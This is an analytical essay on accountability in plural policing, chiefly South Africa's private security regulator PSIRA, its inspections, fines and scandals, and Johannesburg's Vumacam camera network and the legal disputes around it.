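*Publics of policing* (Cooper-Knock, Berg and Diphoorn, 2023) argues that both camps are too generous to the state. It claims that no police force has ever served "the public", only "a public", meaning a limited group whose members share some idea of what a safe life looks like and who belongs in it. In its account, the police protect that group well and treat others as suspects. The paper attributes this exclusion to structural causes that reform will not remove, rather than to bad officers.

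Private security also creates publics. South African companies have a commercial reason to turn a street of separate customers into a community, so they sponsor local events and attend meetings about crime. Membership doesn't always protect people from the guards. In some inner-city apartment blocks, landlords use fingerprint or similar checks to lock out tenants who are behind on their bills. Cooper-Knock and colleagues would ask the same questions about a landlord, a security company and a police force: on what terms do people belong, and what do those who don't belong lose?

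Cooper-Knock and colleagues' argument risks equating police who fail in a public duty with private security that never had one. The public police are supposed to serve all citizens equally, and Lister and Jones cite the criminologist Lucia Zedner for the view that this principle matters even though forces repeatedly fail to live up to it. A neighbourhood that the police neglect can appeal to the principle, whereas the boy in the mall has no similar claim against the owner. Cooper-Knock and colleagues also take no position on how a society should organise policing, which gives reformers little guidance. They answer that talk of "the public" hides who has power, and that people need to see this power before they can mobilise against it.

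The government's promise to protect people is hard to enforce in court. According to Bayley and Shearing, American courts have held that the Constitution guarantees no minimum level of protection, and a government that neglects to protect people is liable for damages only in a few circumstances. The promise has more force in politics, because neglected citizens can vote against a mayor, whereas they have no vote on a security company's contract.

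### Many hands

All three positions face the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. The council committee faced it in the invented camera case, and it can arise even if everyone tells the truth.

Responsibility in a mall can also be split among so many people that nobody answers for a mistake. Suppose a shop manager reports a thief, the police supply an old photograph, a camera operator picks out the wrong man, and a guard removes him under a rule that the owner wrote. The manager only made a report, and the police never asked anyone to act on the photograph. The operator sent an alert but left the decision to the guard, who was following instructions. The owner took no part in the removal. Each contribution seems too small to justify the whole blame, so the man may find that nobody answers for what happened to him. Holley, Mutongwizo and Shearing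 (2020), in *Conceptualizing Policing and Security*, expect private security to expand further and to include nonhuman providers. If software picks out the face, its supplier also shares responsibility.

English police officers answer to a chief constable, who answers to an elected commissioner. Lister and Jones point out that a policing network, unlike this hierarchy, has nobody at the top who answers for everyone else. Its contracts often contain confidentiality clauses, so outsiders may be unable to find out who agreed to do what.

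*Entanglements of Private Security and Community Policing in South Africa and Swaziland* (Diphoorn and Kyed, 2016) describes a Durban neighbourhood of about 3,000 homes whose residents' organisation made a deal with an armed response company in 2007. The organisation ran three patrol vehicles and the company ran two. In 2008 an officer from each side took part in the same arrest, and both gave statements to the police. The company's officer then said that the other officer had forced him to lie about seeing the suspect leave a house with stolen goods. Each side accused the other of earlier misconduct, and the partnership nearly collapsed. Nobody established which account was true.

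One remedy is to make the auspice (whoever orders the policing) answer for what its providers do, which would stop the mall owner from blaming the security firm. This would have worked less well in Durban, where the residents' organisation both ordered and provided policing. Many residents there could not tell the two groups of officers apart, and a suspect probably could not have either.

### Accountability from below

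Shearing returned to the question with Julie Berg, a criminologist at the University of Glasgow, in *Private Security's Accountabilities within Polycentric Assemblages* (2020). Berg and Shearing drew on field research into partnerships between private security and other policing bodies. They found that companies respond to market pressure, but that this is only one part of a layered system of formal and informal accountability. Most of the accountability came from below and from working relationships, and less came from above through legislation.

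Some research on plural policing borrows an idea from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. In a hierarchy of guardians, oversight depends on the one at the top, whom nobody watches. Arranging the guardians in a circle lets each watch the others, and the failure of one does less damage.

South Africa's City Improvement Districts show how such a circle could work. Cooper-Knock and colleagues explain that a district is created when a majority of ratepayers in an area vote for it. The municipality then collects an extra payment from all of them, and a non-profit company spends the money, much of it on security. If the guards started beating people, shop owners could complain to the non-profit's board, which can dismiss the security firm. Police officers who work beside the guards may hear of the beatings first and refuse to cooperate. The firm needs their help during burglaries, so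 it has a reason to act that week, while a licensing body might take months to hold a hearing.

This advantage helps to explain why Berg and Shearing are more hopeful about private security than many of their colleagues. In a companion chapter, *Polycentric Security Governance* (2020), they argue that bodies outside the state can help to provide effective and inclusive security for the collective good. Isham Jassat reached a gloomier conclusion in *Fragmentation, Commodification and the Erosion of Social Accountability and Equity*, a master's dissertation that Berg and Shearing supervised at the University of Cape Town. Jassat argued that accountability under contracts was taking priority over accountability to society, and that this made existing inequalities worse because the public police were weak. Jassat wanted the police to act as regulators alongside non-state regulatory bodies.

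The two views can be reconciled, because a relationship gives someone influence over a company only if the company needs something from that person. Ratepayers have money and the police have information, but a homeless man whom the guards move on each morning has neither.

### People who are nobody's customer

Tessa Diphoorn and Helene Maria Kyed saw both sides of this in their fieldwork. Diphoorn spent 20 months between 2007 and 2010 in Durban studying armed response officers, who drive to a customer's house when an alarm goes off. Kyed spent eight months between 2011 and 2013 with a community policing group in Kwaluseni, a poor settlement beside the main industrial zone of Swaziland (now Eswatini).

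Customers in Durban had a good deal of control. A woman whose neighbours had jointly hired a company said that if it didn't meet their demands, "we'll find a company that does". Elsewhere in the city, a neighbourhood watch of about 50 members distrusted the security companies and encouraged residents to cancel their contracts, and the companies did lose clients. One armed response officer complained that members of the watch monitored him excessively and interfered with his work. No law required them to do this, and it is the kind of pressure from below that Berg and Shearing describe.

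But the same customers asked for things that harmed other people. In mainly white areas of Durban, Cooper-Knock and Diphoorn watched residents use SunCell Watch, a messaging service that relied on technology from private security companies, to warn one another whenever they saw several Black men together. Diphoorn calls this the "bravo mike syndrome", after the radio code for a Black man. A company that refused to respond to such warnings would have risked its contracts. Making it more accountable to its customers could therefore have made life worse for the Black men those customers reported.

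Customers of private security sometimes feel uneasy about buying safety only for themselves. In Glenhazel, a Johannesburg suburb, Jewish residents paid for an armed force to patrol the streets around their homes. Some of them felt this unease, which was one reason the scheme expanded until Jewish residents were a minority in the area it covered. The expansion protected many more people, but the guards still set out to make life difficult for unfamiliar Black men, especially those walking in groups, according to research that Cooper-Knock and colleagues cite.

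Kyed found much worse in Swaziland, where no law regulated private security and companies around Kwaluseni secretly paid members of the community police to do violent work for them. One company director said his guards came back looking "a bit bashed" after the community police had questioned them about thefts. He also said his company had used the group to burn the houses and fields of shack dwellers who stole metal from nearby factories. A senior guard said the arrangement suited the companies because they feared being sued if they beat suspects themselves, while victims would find it hard to sue the community police, who were ordinary people.

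Here the companies benefited from spreading responsibility among many people, and they paid to do so. They wanted the results of the violence without having to answer for it, so they had others carry it out and kept the connection secret. Those involved worked together smoothly. The factories got their stolen goods back, and the community police received up to 3,000 emalangeni for a successful case and nothing for a failure. The guards and shack-dwellers who suffered were not party to any of these deals.

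Swaziland had no licensing law and a weak police force, so South African partnerships may work differently, and one settlement can't show how common such deals are. But the director was describing his own company's conduct and had little reason to invent it. The case shows at least that a network can effectively hold its members to their agreements while giving its victims nothing.

People outside the network need a forum they can use without paying. A complaints office may not be enough. Lister and Jones cite English research on assaults by nightclub bouncers, which found that people with good grounds for complaint often did not go to an outside body. A shack-dweller whose house has burned down is even less likely to file a complaint. An overseer would have to look for such cases itself, and would need authority over the people who paid for the violence as well as those who committed it.

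### The board that Patten proposed

Northern Ireland came close to creating an overseer with a wider remit. After the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, an independent commission led by the British politician Chris Patten drew up plans to reform policing. Clifford Shearing was a member. The commission's 1999 report proposed a Policing Board, a name it chose over "Police Board" because it wanted the body to look beyond the police to what other people and organisations could do for public safety. According to Bayley and Shearing, the board would have regulated all the agencies involved in providing security.

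The board was to have 19 members, ten from the parties in the Northern Ireland Assembly and nine independents. The commission also wanted local boards that could spend a small amount of council tax revenue on extra services bought from the police, another public agency or a private company. This would have made the local boards, whose members would include elected councillors, auspices in their own right. A poor district could have ordered its own patrols and dismissed a company that mistreated people.

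The British Parliament created the board through the Police (Northern Ireland) Act 2000, and it began work in November 2001. It kept the name and the 19 members, but its main duties concern the police. It must ensure that the force is efficient and effective, and hold the chief constable to account. The local bodies could consult residents and monitor the police, but they did not get the power to buy services. Unionist politicians had feared that the money would go to paramilitary groups, a serious worry where such groups already punished suspected criminals themselves.

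The Security Industry Authority (SIA) has licensed private guards in Northern Ireland since 2009, while a different body oversees the police. A teenager thrown out of a Belfast mall can complain to the SIA about the guard. If he objects to the rule the guard was enforcing, he still has to take it up with the mall's owner, unless the rule breaks discrimination law.

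## How does South Africa regulate private security, and how well does it work?

South Africa's Private Security Industry Regulatory Authority (PSIRA) licenses individual guards, as the SIA does in Britain, but it can also inspect security companies, search their offices and stop them trading. It oversees an industry with about 3.4 active security officers for each national police employee. *Private security 'opens door to crime'* (Mabena, 2026) reports 637,675 active security officers and 17,146 active companies in September, and The Daily Friend's *SAPS tightens finances, but struggles with forensics, violence* reports 187,681 police employees in 2024/25.

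The number of companies has grown much faster than the number of guards. Parliament's Portfolio Committee on Police (2023) counted 15,113 active companies in March 2023, 86 percent more than in 2014, while active guards had increased by only 19 percent, to 577,444. The average company therefore shrank from about 60 guards to 38, and the regulator's inspectors now need many more visits to check the same number of guards.

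### A board with the industry on it

The apartheid government passed the first law to regulate private security, the Security Officers Act, in 1987. The act created a Security Officers' Board, which registered guards and companies and decided who qualified. People from the industry sat on the board, and security associations influenced how the law was drafted and carried out (Berg and Nouveau, *Re-imagining private security in South Africa*, 2011). The state regarded the industry as an ally at the time. Another law gave guards at fuel plants, military bases and other "key points" powers of arrest, search and seizure.

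Berg and Nouveau describe the 1987 system as a form of "enforced self-regulation", a term they take from John Braithwaite. In Braithwaite's 1982 proposal, each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and the law punishes the company if it breaks them. For example, a company that transports cash might write a rule that two guards must be present whenever a van's door opens. The company can draw on its experience of where robbers strike, which the agency lacks. Once the agency approves the rule, it can have the company fined for opening a van with only one guard present.

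The approach uses the company's knowledge without leaving enforcement to its goodwill, but the agency must still be able to tell a good rule from one that merely suits the company. South Africa's version gave the industry more influence, because people from the industry helped run the body that enforced the rules. The Act also did not cover in-house guards, whom businesses employ directly to protect their own property. Berg and Nouveau conclude that the Act was meant to protect the industry's interests, while later laws were meant to protect the public. Parliament amended the Act three times in the 1990s and then replaced it.

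### What the 2001 Act requires

The *Private Security Industry Regulation Act, 2001* (Government Gazette, 2002) created PSIRA. The Act forbids anyone except the state's own security services to provide a security service for payment or other benefit without registering. It defines security services very broadly, including guarding people or property "in any manner", responding to alarms, keeping order at sports matches, private investigation, security training and locksmiths' work. The definition also covers installing security equipment, including closed-circuit television, and monitoring signals from it, so a camera company such as Vumacam has to register.

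If two partners want to start a security company with 40 guards, they and their managers must each register in person and supply fingerprints. They must be adult citizens or permanent residents, have the required training, and have no conviction in the past ten years for any of a long list of offences, from murder to perjury. PSIRA can also refuse people with older convictions or those under investigation or prosecution for a listed offence. The company must show that it has the premises and capacity to do the work, and its guards must register too. Serving police officers and soldiers can't register.

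The police minister issues a code of conduct for security companies after consulting PSIRA's governing Council. The code binds even companies that have failed to register. It must set out duties to the public as well as to customers, and rules to ensure that guards receive at least the minimum wage.

PSIRA's inspectors may enter a company's premises at any reasonable time without warning. They can search for records, open safes, question managers and copy or seize documents. They can use the company's computers to find records, or make its staff help them. Anyone who obstructs an inspector, refuses to answer without a lawful excuse or produces a false document risks up to five years in prison. Every police officer has the same powers of inspection. If PSIRA lacks the expertise for a particular visit, it can appoint an outside specialist as an inspector for that visit, with full powers. It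 could, for example, take a software engineer to inspect a camera company.

If the inspectors find wrongdoing, PSIRA can bring a disciplinary case against the company, which may end in a fine. It can suspend a registration as soon as there is a plausible case of misconduct, and withdraw it after a finding of guilt. It can also ask the High Court to stop a company whose activities might seriously harm the public. The company can appeal against a suspension, a withdrawal or a finding of misconduct to a committee appointed by the minister. The committee's members must be independent of PSIRA and the industry. Providing security services without registering is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence and ten for a second.

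Customers also commit a crime if they hire an unregistered company, knowingly or through carelessness, and can be imprisoned for up to two years. In Bayley and Shearing's terms, the law therefore covers the auspice (the customer) as well as the provider (the company). But it does much less to regulate what customers ask a registered company to do.

### The Council, the minister and the fees

The 2001 Act removed the industry from the regulator's governing body. The minister appoints PSIRA's five-member Council in consultation with the cabinet. Nobody with a financial interest in private security can join, nor can anyone who represents its employers or workers. The Council may set up advisory committees from the industry but doesn't have to follow their advice. It appoints and supervises PSIRA's director, answers to the minister and must present an annual report to parliament. If PSIRA performs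 badly, the minister can issue instructions, take over a task or dissolve the Council and appoint another.

This arrangement protects PSIRA from the industry better than from the government. The minister can remove a councillor for any "sound reason" and issues policy directions that PSIRA must follow. The Act also requires PSIRA to regulate in the interest of both the public and the industry, whose status it must "promote, maintain and protect", and these two aims can conflict.

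PSIRA gets almost all its money from the people it regulates and receives no regular budget from the state, so no finance minister can punish it for a difficult investigation by cutting its grant. In 2022/23 it spent R383 million and ended the year with a surplus of about R70 million, which it could keep. The committee's report puts revenue at R425 million, but the items it lists add up to R452 million, which fits the spending and surplus.

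PSIRA relies on annual fees from the companies it regulates, so their finances affect its own. The committee reported that most companies were struggling to pay these fees and that the funding model was no longer viable. PSIRA wrote off R14 million of debt that year, about as much as the fines it imposed in one recent year. The 2001 Act repealed the 1987 law but kept its provisions on fees until a new law on levies could replace them. In 2023, PSIRA and the Treasury were still reviewing that new law.

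### An amendment that waited

Parliament passed an Amendment Act in 2014, but President Cyril Ramaphosa did not sign it until 2021. Its most controversial clause would require South Africans to own at least 51 percent of a security company, which alarmed foreign owners. In October 2023 PSIRA told the committee that the Act was still not in operation.

The delay has weakened checks on people already in the industry. The Amendment Act would make guards and companies renew their registrations, and PSIRA would check their criminal records again each time. PSIRA told the committee that it was checking people who re-registered, but could not fully enforce the new rule until the Act took effect. Many people could go unchecked, because the register held 2.8 million security officers in March 2023 and only one in five was active. Someone who registered with a clean record ten years ago, left the industry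 and then committed a robbery may still be on the register.

### How often an inspector calls

PSIRA reported 43,642 inspections in 2022/23, of which 36,406 were checks on individual guards. The rest were visits to 7,236 companies, or 48 percent of the 15,113 active in March 2023. On average, a company could expect a visit about once every two years, and a guard could expect a check about once every 16 years.

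PSiRA's *Portfolio Committee on Police Performance Report* (2022) counted 6,851 company inspections in 2021/22, when there were about 11,500 active companies, so inspectors reached about 59 percent of them. They inspected 385 more companies the next year but covered a smaller share, because the number of companies had grown by 31 percent.

A company that nobody complains about may wait much longer than these averages, because complaints and police requests prompt many of the visits. Even if PSIRA chose companies at random each year, about one in seven would go three years without a visit at the 2022/23 rate. PSIRA's chief executive, Manabela Chauke, has said it tries to inspect every company annually, as far as its budget and staff allow, according to ProtectionWeb's *PSiRA has revoked thousands of private security company registrations over non-compliance*. PSIRA's law enforcement division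 had 184 staff in March 2023, or one for every 82 active companies.

PSIRA has looked for cheaper ways to learn what companies are doing. In 2021/22 it asked them to fill in a questionnaire about their own compliance, hoping that 40 percent would do so. Only 28 percent did, and many of the answers were duplicates. Because the questionnaire was voluntary, companies with something to hide had little reason to fill it in. PSIRA wanted to make it compulsory.

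Companies also under-report how many guards they employ. PSIRA therefore encourages guards to look themselves up online and call a hotline if their employer has not listed them. This is sensible because guards know the truth and have a reason to tell it, though a guard who needs the job may still keep quiet. Companies committed most of their violations at night and on weekends, when they believed inspectors did not work, so PSIRA also created a special unit for those hours.

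### Fines and lost registrations

In 2022/23 PSIRA opened 1,680 misconduct cases against companies, 828 of them about paying guards less than the legal minimum. It also reported 991 arrests, mostly connected with unregistered guards and undocumented foreign workers, and referred 859 of them for prosecution. These figures show that PSIRA enforces labour and registration rules on a fairly large scale, but they provide less evidence of how guards treat the public.

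Fines fell from R25.5 million in 2021/22 to R14 million, apparently in the following year, when PSIRA also withdrew about 203 company registrations. According to ProtectionWeb, Chauke said that over an earlier five-year period PSIRA prosecuted over 8,700 cases, imposed R100 million in fines and withdrew over 4,400 company registrations. That averages about 880 withdrawals a year, more than four times the number PSIRA gave parliament. The larger total may include companies that gave up their registrations voluntarily, but neither source explains the difference.

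R100 million in fines over 8,700 cases averages about R11,500 per case, or some $600. A company that underpays each of 40 guards by R500 a month would save R240,000 a year, about twenty times the average fine, and might not be inspected for two years. Some of the cases probably involved individual guards, so companies may have paid more than the average. Even so, a company that cheats on wages has more to fear from losing its registration than from a fine.

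PSIRA says it won every case of this kind that it prosecuted in 2021/22, and it credits better inspections. But a perfect record can also mean that a regulator avoids difficult cases. It takes a minute to check whether a guard is registered, but months to prove that a company ordered its guards to beat somebody, and the witnesses may be afraid.

PSIRA can act quickly when the facts are already public. In July 2024 police arrested 95 Libyans at an illegal military training camp near White River, in the north-east of the country. On 7 August PSIRA suspended the registration of Militas Dei Security Services, the training company behind the camp.

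### All targets met, and a qualified audit

In May 2026 Parliament's police committee examined PSIRA's annual report for 2024/25. PSIRA had met all its targets, but it had no Council and had received a qualified audit, meaning the auditor could not accept part of its accounts (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). The committee also found the vacancies in PSIRA's law enforcement division unacceptable.

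Without a Council, PSIRA's chief executive was both running the organisation and supervising it. The Council had all five members in October 2022, and the Act requires the minister to fill vacancies within a reasonable time. The ministry said appointments were under way. The committee's chairman, Ian Cameron, called the lack of a Council a grave gap in a body already dealing with possible fraud.

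PSIRA chooses targets that it can meet by doing more of what it already does. In 2022/23 it planned to inspect 5,325 companies, 35 percent of those active at the end of the year, and exceeded that number by more than a third. It scored 100 percent for law enforcement, although more than half of all companies were not inspected. None of the six law enforcement targets measured whether guards had become less violent or companies more honest. Much as in Bovens's "accountability trap", PSIRA had become good at satisfying its annual review and could have kept doing so whether or not the industry's behaviour improved.

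The possible fraud involved a training programme that PSIRA ran with the state's Unemployment Insurance Fund from 2019. The fund proposed the training companies, and PSIRA hired them without checking them properly. PSIRA admitted this to the committee in 2023 and said it had assumed the fund had followed the correct procedure. One company received more than R30 million before providing any training. By May 2026 nobody had recovered the money or taken meaningful disciplinary action. In a speech in parliament, *PSIRA must ensure stronger compliance in the private security sector* (2026), the African Christian Democratic Party cited reports that only 118 of 6,500 trainees had received accreditation.

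In June 2026 Ramaphosa authorised the Special Investigating Unit, the state's corruption investigators, to look into a R130 million training contract. According to SAnews' *SIU executes search and seizure operation at PSIRA* (2026), PSIRA handed over only some of the documents the unit requested and left out a full year's worth. In September investigators searched PSIRA's head office with a warrant.

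The committee was a persistent forum in Bovens's sense. It called PSIRA in, asked good questions about the money and published harsh judgements. By November 2025 it had already complained that PSIRA and the police kept breaking procurement rules (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). But the committee can't dismiss an official or appoint a Council, and those who could were slow to act. Consequences came only when a body with search powers took over, seven years after the programme began.

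### Guns and criminal owners

A security company is useful to criminals because it can obtain guns legally. Criminals also use such companies to win corrupt contracts, intimidate rivals and run protection rackets, according to *Criminal links of South Africa's private security companies also require scrutiny* (Institute for Security Studies, August 2026). Investigators have linked some of the weapons used in political killings to private security firms.

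Its main example is Vusimuzi "Cat" Matlala, a businessman who is on trial for procurement fraud and three cases of attempted murder. PSIRA registered his company in 2017. Matlala had been convicted only once, in 2001, but police had arrested him and prosecutors had charged him more than a dozen times. If the conviction was for an offence on the Act's list, it stopped barring him automatically after ten years, although PSIRA could have refused the registration. An allegedly corrupt relationship with a senior municipal police officer later allowed him to fit police blue lights to the company's vehicles. PSIRA announced a review of the registration in October 2025, more than two years after that relationship came to light, and had not announced a result by August 2026.

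Vetting under the 2001 Act checks for past convictions, which a careful criminal may not have. It covers a company's directors and managers but not shareholders who hold neither role, so the real owner could put a relative with a clean record in charge. Identifying such an owner requires financial investigators and information from the police, and officers paid by the owner are unlikely to provide that information.

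Security companies reported an average of 138 firearms lost or stolen each month, compared with about 55 for the police, according to police figures from 2024. The companies have more than three times as many people, so the police lost slightly more guns per employee. But many guards are unarmed, so it is hard to say which side looks after its weapons better. PSIRA inspected 2,285 companies with firearms licences in 2022/23, but when the committee asked whether any firearm cases had led to convictions, PSIRA did not have that information at hand.

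A licence check can miss unlicensed guns. *Murder, robberies and illegal firearms tarnish private security reputation* (Mabena, 2026) reported that police had seized 100 illegal firearms at a security company in Soweto.

### Good employers and bad neighbours

Berg and Nouveau argued in 2011 that PSIRA regulated private security as a business when it should have regulated it as a public service. A PSIRA official told one of them in 2006 that inspectors checked whether guards were registered, trained and properly paid, but "we don't really get involved in criminal issues as such". PSIRA handed those cases to the police, so a company could pass every inspection even if its guards regularly beat homeless people.

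The information needed to detect such a habit existed. Companies must tell PSIRA within ten days if a guard's use of a firearm kills or injures someone or causes damage. But PSIRA published only the number of criminal cases, and Berg and Nouveau found that no institution routinely studied them for patterns. If one company's guards shot five people in a year, five police stations might each investigate one shooting without connecting it to the others.

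PSIRA has since done more to address violence and weapons. The African Christian Democratic Party's speech mentions 851 confiscated firearms and an investigation into six Durban guards who assaulted a homeless man, though that investigation still depended on a stranger having filmed the assault. The large share of wage cases in PSIRA's 2022/23 caseload also suggests that Berg and Nouveau's description is still broadly right.

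Berg and Nouveau's claim that the law ignored in-house security is less convincing. The text in the Government Gazette allows inspectors to examine anyone who employs a security officer, and parts of the code of conduct apply to businesses that guard only their own property. Their account of what happens in practice is more convincing. Nouveau spent a year studying one business and a semester working for the security company it had hired. Staff were stealing valuable goods from a warehouse, and the security company investigated them, partly by using lie-detector tests. The business held its own disciplinary hearing. It told the police only after the investigation was over, and the security company then gave them its evidence. An employee whom investigators had treated unfairly would have had to complain to PSIRA personally, because nobody outside the business knew about the investigation.

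Berg and Nouveau found that such companies still had to satisfy other people, and they call this "regulation through association". A security company gets work if it has a good reputation, useful contacts and the right technology. Clients know one another and talk, so a company that botches an investigation may lose several of them at once. This keeps out incompetent newcomers that a licensing body might let through, and it works without inspectors.

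But clients reward companies for giving them what they want, which may be illegal. Some clients ignored it when investigators used friends in the police to get confidential information, and having such friends could make a company more attractive. Nouveau observed only one client and one security company, so the research can't show how common this is. It does fit what Diphoorn and Kyed saw in Durban and Swaziland, where companies worked hard to please the people they depended on and sometimes harmed others as a result.

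### Regulating the function

Berg and Nouveau suggest regulating the job, whoever does it, because police officers, guards and neighbourhood watches often do the same work. Suppose a man is stopped and searched on a Cape Town street. He complains to the police watchdog if a police officer searched him, or to PSIRA if a guard did. If they searched him together, each may blame the other, and neither watchdog can examine the whole incident. A regulator of street patrols could set one rule for searches and question both the officer and the guard.

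Berg and Nouveau would let the state join the security industry's networks as a partner to learn what goes on inside them, while keeping its power to make and enforce law. They also mention meta-regulation, in which the state oversees other regulators. A security association could discipline its own members, for example, while PSIRA checked whether it punished serious offences or only embarrassing ones. Companies whose work poses little danger to the public would face fewer checks than those that send out armed guards. Berg and Nouveau cite the Patten commission's plan for a Policing Board as a model, and they call for a commission to study South African policing as a whole before anyone redesigns it.

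The proposal would solve the problem of overlapping responsibility but create others. Berg and Nouveau want non-state institutions to have seats on the new regulators. If security companies got some of those seats, the industry would be back inside the regulator, which the 2001 Act was meant to prevent. A regulator of functions would also need to understand police work, private contracts and local politics, and would have to confront the police when necessary. South Africa has struggled to keep the five seats on a simpler body's Council filled. Filling those seats and the inspectors' vacancies would be quicker than creating a new regulator, and probably more useful in the short run.

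Kenya shows why the idea is still worth considering. Berg and Nouveau noted that Kenya and Uganda were modelling their rules on South Africa's, at least on paper, and Kenya passed its own private security law in 2016. Kenyan guards are mostly unarmed, however. In later research in Nairobi, Diphoorn found that security companies provide vehicles and the police provide armed officers to ride in them. A licensing body like PSIRA could check the company and its driver, but the officer would answer to the police. If the company's control room sent the car to the wrong house and the officer shot the wrong person, an investigator would need authority over both the company and the officer to examine the mistake properly.

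## Who controls the private camera network in Johannesburg?

Parliament wrote PSIRA's rules mainly with guards in mind, but they also apply to Vumacam, which sells camera feeds and alerts to the companies that dispatch them. Vumacam began as a joint venture between Imfezeko Holdings and Vumatel, which lays fibre-optic cable for home internet. TechCentral reported that at its launch in February 2019, Vumacam planned to spend about R500 million on 15,000 cameras in Johannesburg and to install most of them within a year. Many suburbs already had cameras, but each residents' association or security company ran its own, so they lost sight of a getaway car when it crossed into the next suburb. Vumatel's cables could connect the cameras into one network.

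The network has grown much more slowly than planned. In 2025/26 the government of Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, had access to 7,271 Vumacam cameras, according to ITWeb's *Thousands of cameras to help catch Ekurhuleni killer* (2026). The province had only 960 cameras of its own, so Vumacam, a private company, supplied nearly nine in ten of the cameras it could use. Moyo (2026), in *Vandals target Gauteng’s CCTV camera network*, puts the cost of the provincial network at R124 million and reports that vandals and thieves had put several cameras out of action.

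### From a number plate to a patrol car

Vumacam's platform, Proof 360, compares the plates of passing cars with several lists. The police maintain one, which can include warnings that the people in a car are armed. Vumacam's customers share another. Pulitzer Center's *South Africa’s Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022) describes how the shared list works. If a guard sees an armed robbery, the security company can enter the getaway car's plate at once, and every other company on the platform can start looking for it. Getting a police case number can take 48 hours, and the platform deletes any plate on the shared list that still has no case number by then.

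Each customer can also keep a private list of plates, which nobody has to vet. A control-room worker could add a former partner's plate and learn whenever that car passed a camera, and the former partner would have no way of finding out.

Software from a company called iSentry produces a second kind of alert, based on activity rather than license plates. It analyzes 100 hours of footage from a camera to learn what normally happens there, then flags whatever looks unusual. Customers can add rules, such as a line that nobody should cross. In one control room, reporters watched the software flag a man for running, a woman for texting in a hall and another woman for walking too close to a car. A worker dismissed all three alerts. If the worker had escalated one, a dispatcher might have sent a guard or called the police.

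Vumacam says its cameras read about 12 million plates a day and flag about 55,000 "vehicles of interest", or one reading in 218. A listed car driving across the city may trigger several flags. Other counts are much lower. TopAuto's *Gauteng's crime-fighting street pole cameras a big success* reports 14,255 alerts about suspicious vehicles for the first half of 2024, or 78 a day. The larger figure probably includes every match the software makes, and the smaller one only those that somebody followed up.

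A control room run by Vumacam does much of the sorting of camera alerts for the province. According to Creamer Media's *Gauteng e-govt dept, Vumacam look to augment tech partnership to tackle crime* (2024), it apparently filters out 99.5 percent of alerts as false and escalates the other 0.5 percent. This protects many drivers from a pointless stop, but it also means that the company whose software produces the false alerts also counts them. The public doesn't know how many come from misread plates, how many from out-of-date lists and how many from people who were just running.

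### Who buys access

Police forces and companies registered with PSIRA, the private security regulator, can subscribe to Vumacam's network. In 2019 subscribers paid R730 (about $50 at the time) a month for each camera, and by March 2021 Vumacam had 50 security companies as customers. It later planned to charge a flat fee for the whole network, which would let it put cameras in areas where nobody nearby was paying.

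The police sometimes used the network without subscribing. According to the Pulitzer Center's report, officers asked security companies to look things up for them because police procedure required them to open an enquiry docket first. Opening a docket is tedious, but it creates a record of who asked for a search and why, which may not exist when an officer uses a private control room instead.

In March 2023 Johannesburg's public safety department signed a formal agreement with Vumacam under which alerts also go to the city's operations centre (TimesLIVE, *Vumacam captures around 4,500 suspicious vehicles and activities in Joburg daily*, 2023). In 2024 the province got access to the whole Gauteng network and to 5,000 partner cameras elsewhere, and Vumacam agreed to expand into townships, informal settlements and workers' hostels (TechCentral). In September 2026 the province offered the cameras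 to detectives investigating the deaths of nine women in Ekurhuleni. A connected network could help most in a case like this, because the bodies lay in different parts of a large municipality.

### Facial recognition

Vumacam has consistently denied using facial recognition, but its statements about future use have varied. At the 2019 launch, its managing director, Ashleigh Parry, told a reporter that "if we can go there, we will go there". Swart (2021) reports in *Vumacam’s ‘hundreds of thousands of cameras’ will be watching you* that the company still stood by that remark two years later. In 2022, a spokesperson said that Vumacam would not consider the technology until the law regulated it adequately, and that no supplier's version was reliable enough for ethical use.

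NEC XON, which sells facial recognition, has given the denial some outside support. It said in 2022 that it had held tentative talks with Vumacam more than two years earlier about adding the feature, but that the cameras weren't suited to it. People on the street can't check whether the cameras use facial recognition. Thami Nkosi, an activist from Soweto, saw an unusually large camera in the suburb of Rosebank and was sure it was there to recognise faces, but he couldn't tell by looking what software was running.

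Vumacam said in a statement published by IT-Online that its street cameras do not have facial recognition "enabled". Milestone, the video software it uses, accepts add-ons from other companies, including ones that recognise faces. Vumacam says it must approve any software that its customers connect. An inspector could test that by listing the add-ons on the platform and in a sample of customers' control rooms, then returning unannounced a few months later. Finding no facial recognition would offer only limited reassurance, because many people in Johannesburg drive and a number plate can identify a driver's movements almost as well as a face.

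### The roads agency's permits

The Johannesburg Roads Agency (JRA) had little control over the network except through wayleaves, the permits that a company needs to work beside a public road. It granted Vumacam 64 of them between October 2019 and April 2020, according to Mabena's *JRA appeals order over rollout of CCTV cameras*. In June 2020 it stopped accepting applications for cameras. It argued that Vumacam was spying on people's movements and that the applications should wait until a law regulated such cameras. The Right2Know Campaign and the privacy activist Gavin Borrageiro joined the court case between Vumacam and the JRA to support a delay (Power & Associates' *Vumacam (Pty) Ltd v Johannesburg Roads Agency and Another* (2020)).

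Judge Vally ruled against the agency because of the city's by-laws, which defined a wayleave as "a formal approval to carry out work in the road reserve" and stated that the agency "will" issue one if the application met a list of requirements. The list included approval from other city departments, but neither it nor any other law required Vumacam to get approval for collecting and using camera data. The agency therefore couldn't refuse a wayleave because of how Vumacam would use the cameras.

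As a fallback, the agency argued that the law had a gap. The judge replied that the JRA "had no power to decide that the law is deficient". Even if there was a gap, the agency could not suspend its duties until somebody filled it. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr calls the JRA's motives admirable but its conduct unlawful. The judge ordered the agency to decide the applications within seven days and later refused it leave to appeal.

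The agency's acting head, Victor Rambau, conceded in court papers that it had no legislative power to approve CCTV systems, according to The Citizen's *Vumacam not empowered to approve Jozi’s CCTVs, argues JRA boss*. This weakened the agency's case and made the 64 permits hard to explain.

The judgment did not establish that the network respects privacy. Nobody disputed that Vumacam complied with the data protection act, so the court had no reason to test it. The company's chief executive, Ricky Croock, also told the court under oath that the Milestone software was "certified GDPR-compliant" under European law. Swart found that this was untrue, because the body that had assessed Milestone was not yet accredited to issue such certificates. Its assessment also did not cover plate recognition or Proof 360. The mistake probably made no difference to the ruling, which was about roadworks, but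 it shows how easily a false technical claim can go unnoticed in court when the other side doesn't check it.

### PSIRA and the software

Vumacam was reportedly not registered with PSIRA at first. If so, it may have been committing a crime under the 2001 Act. The company's website now lists a PSIRA registration number.

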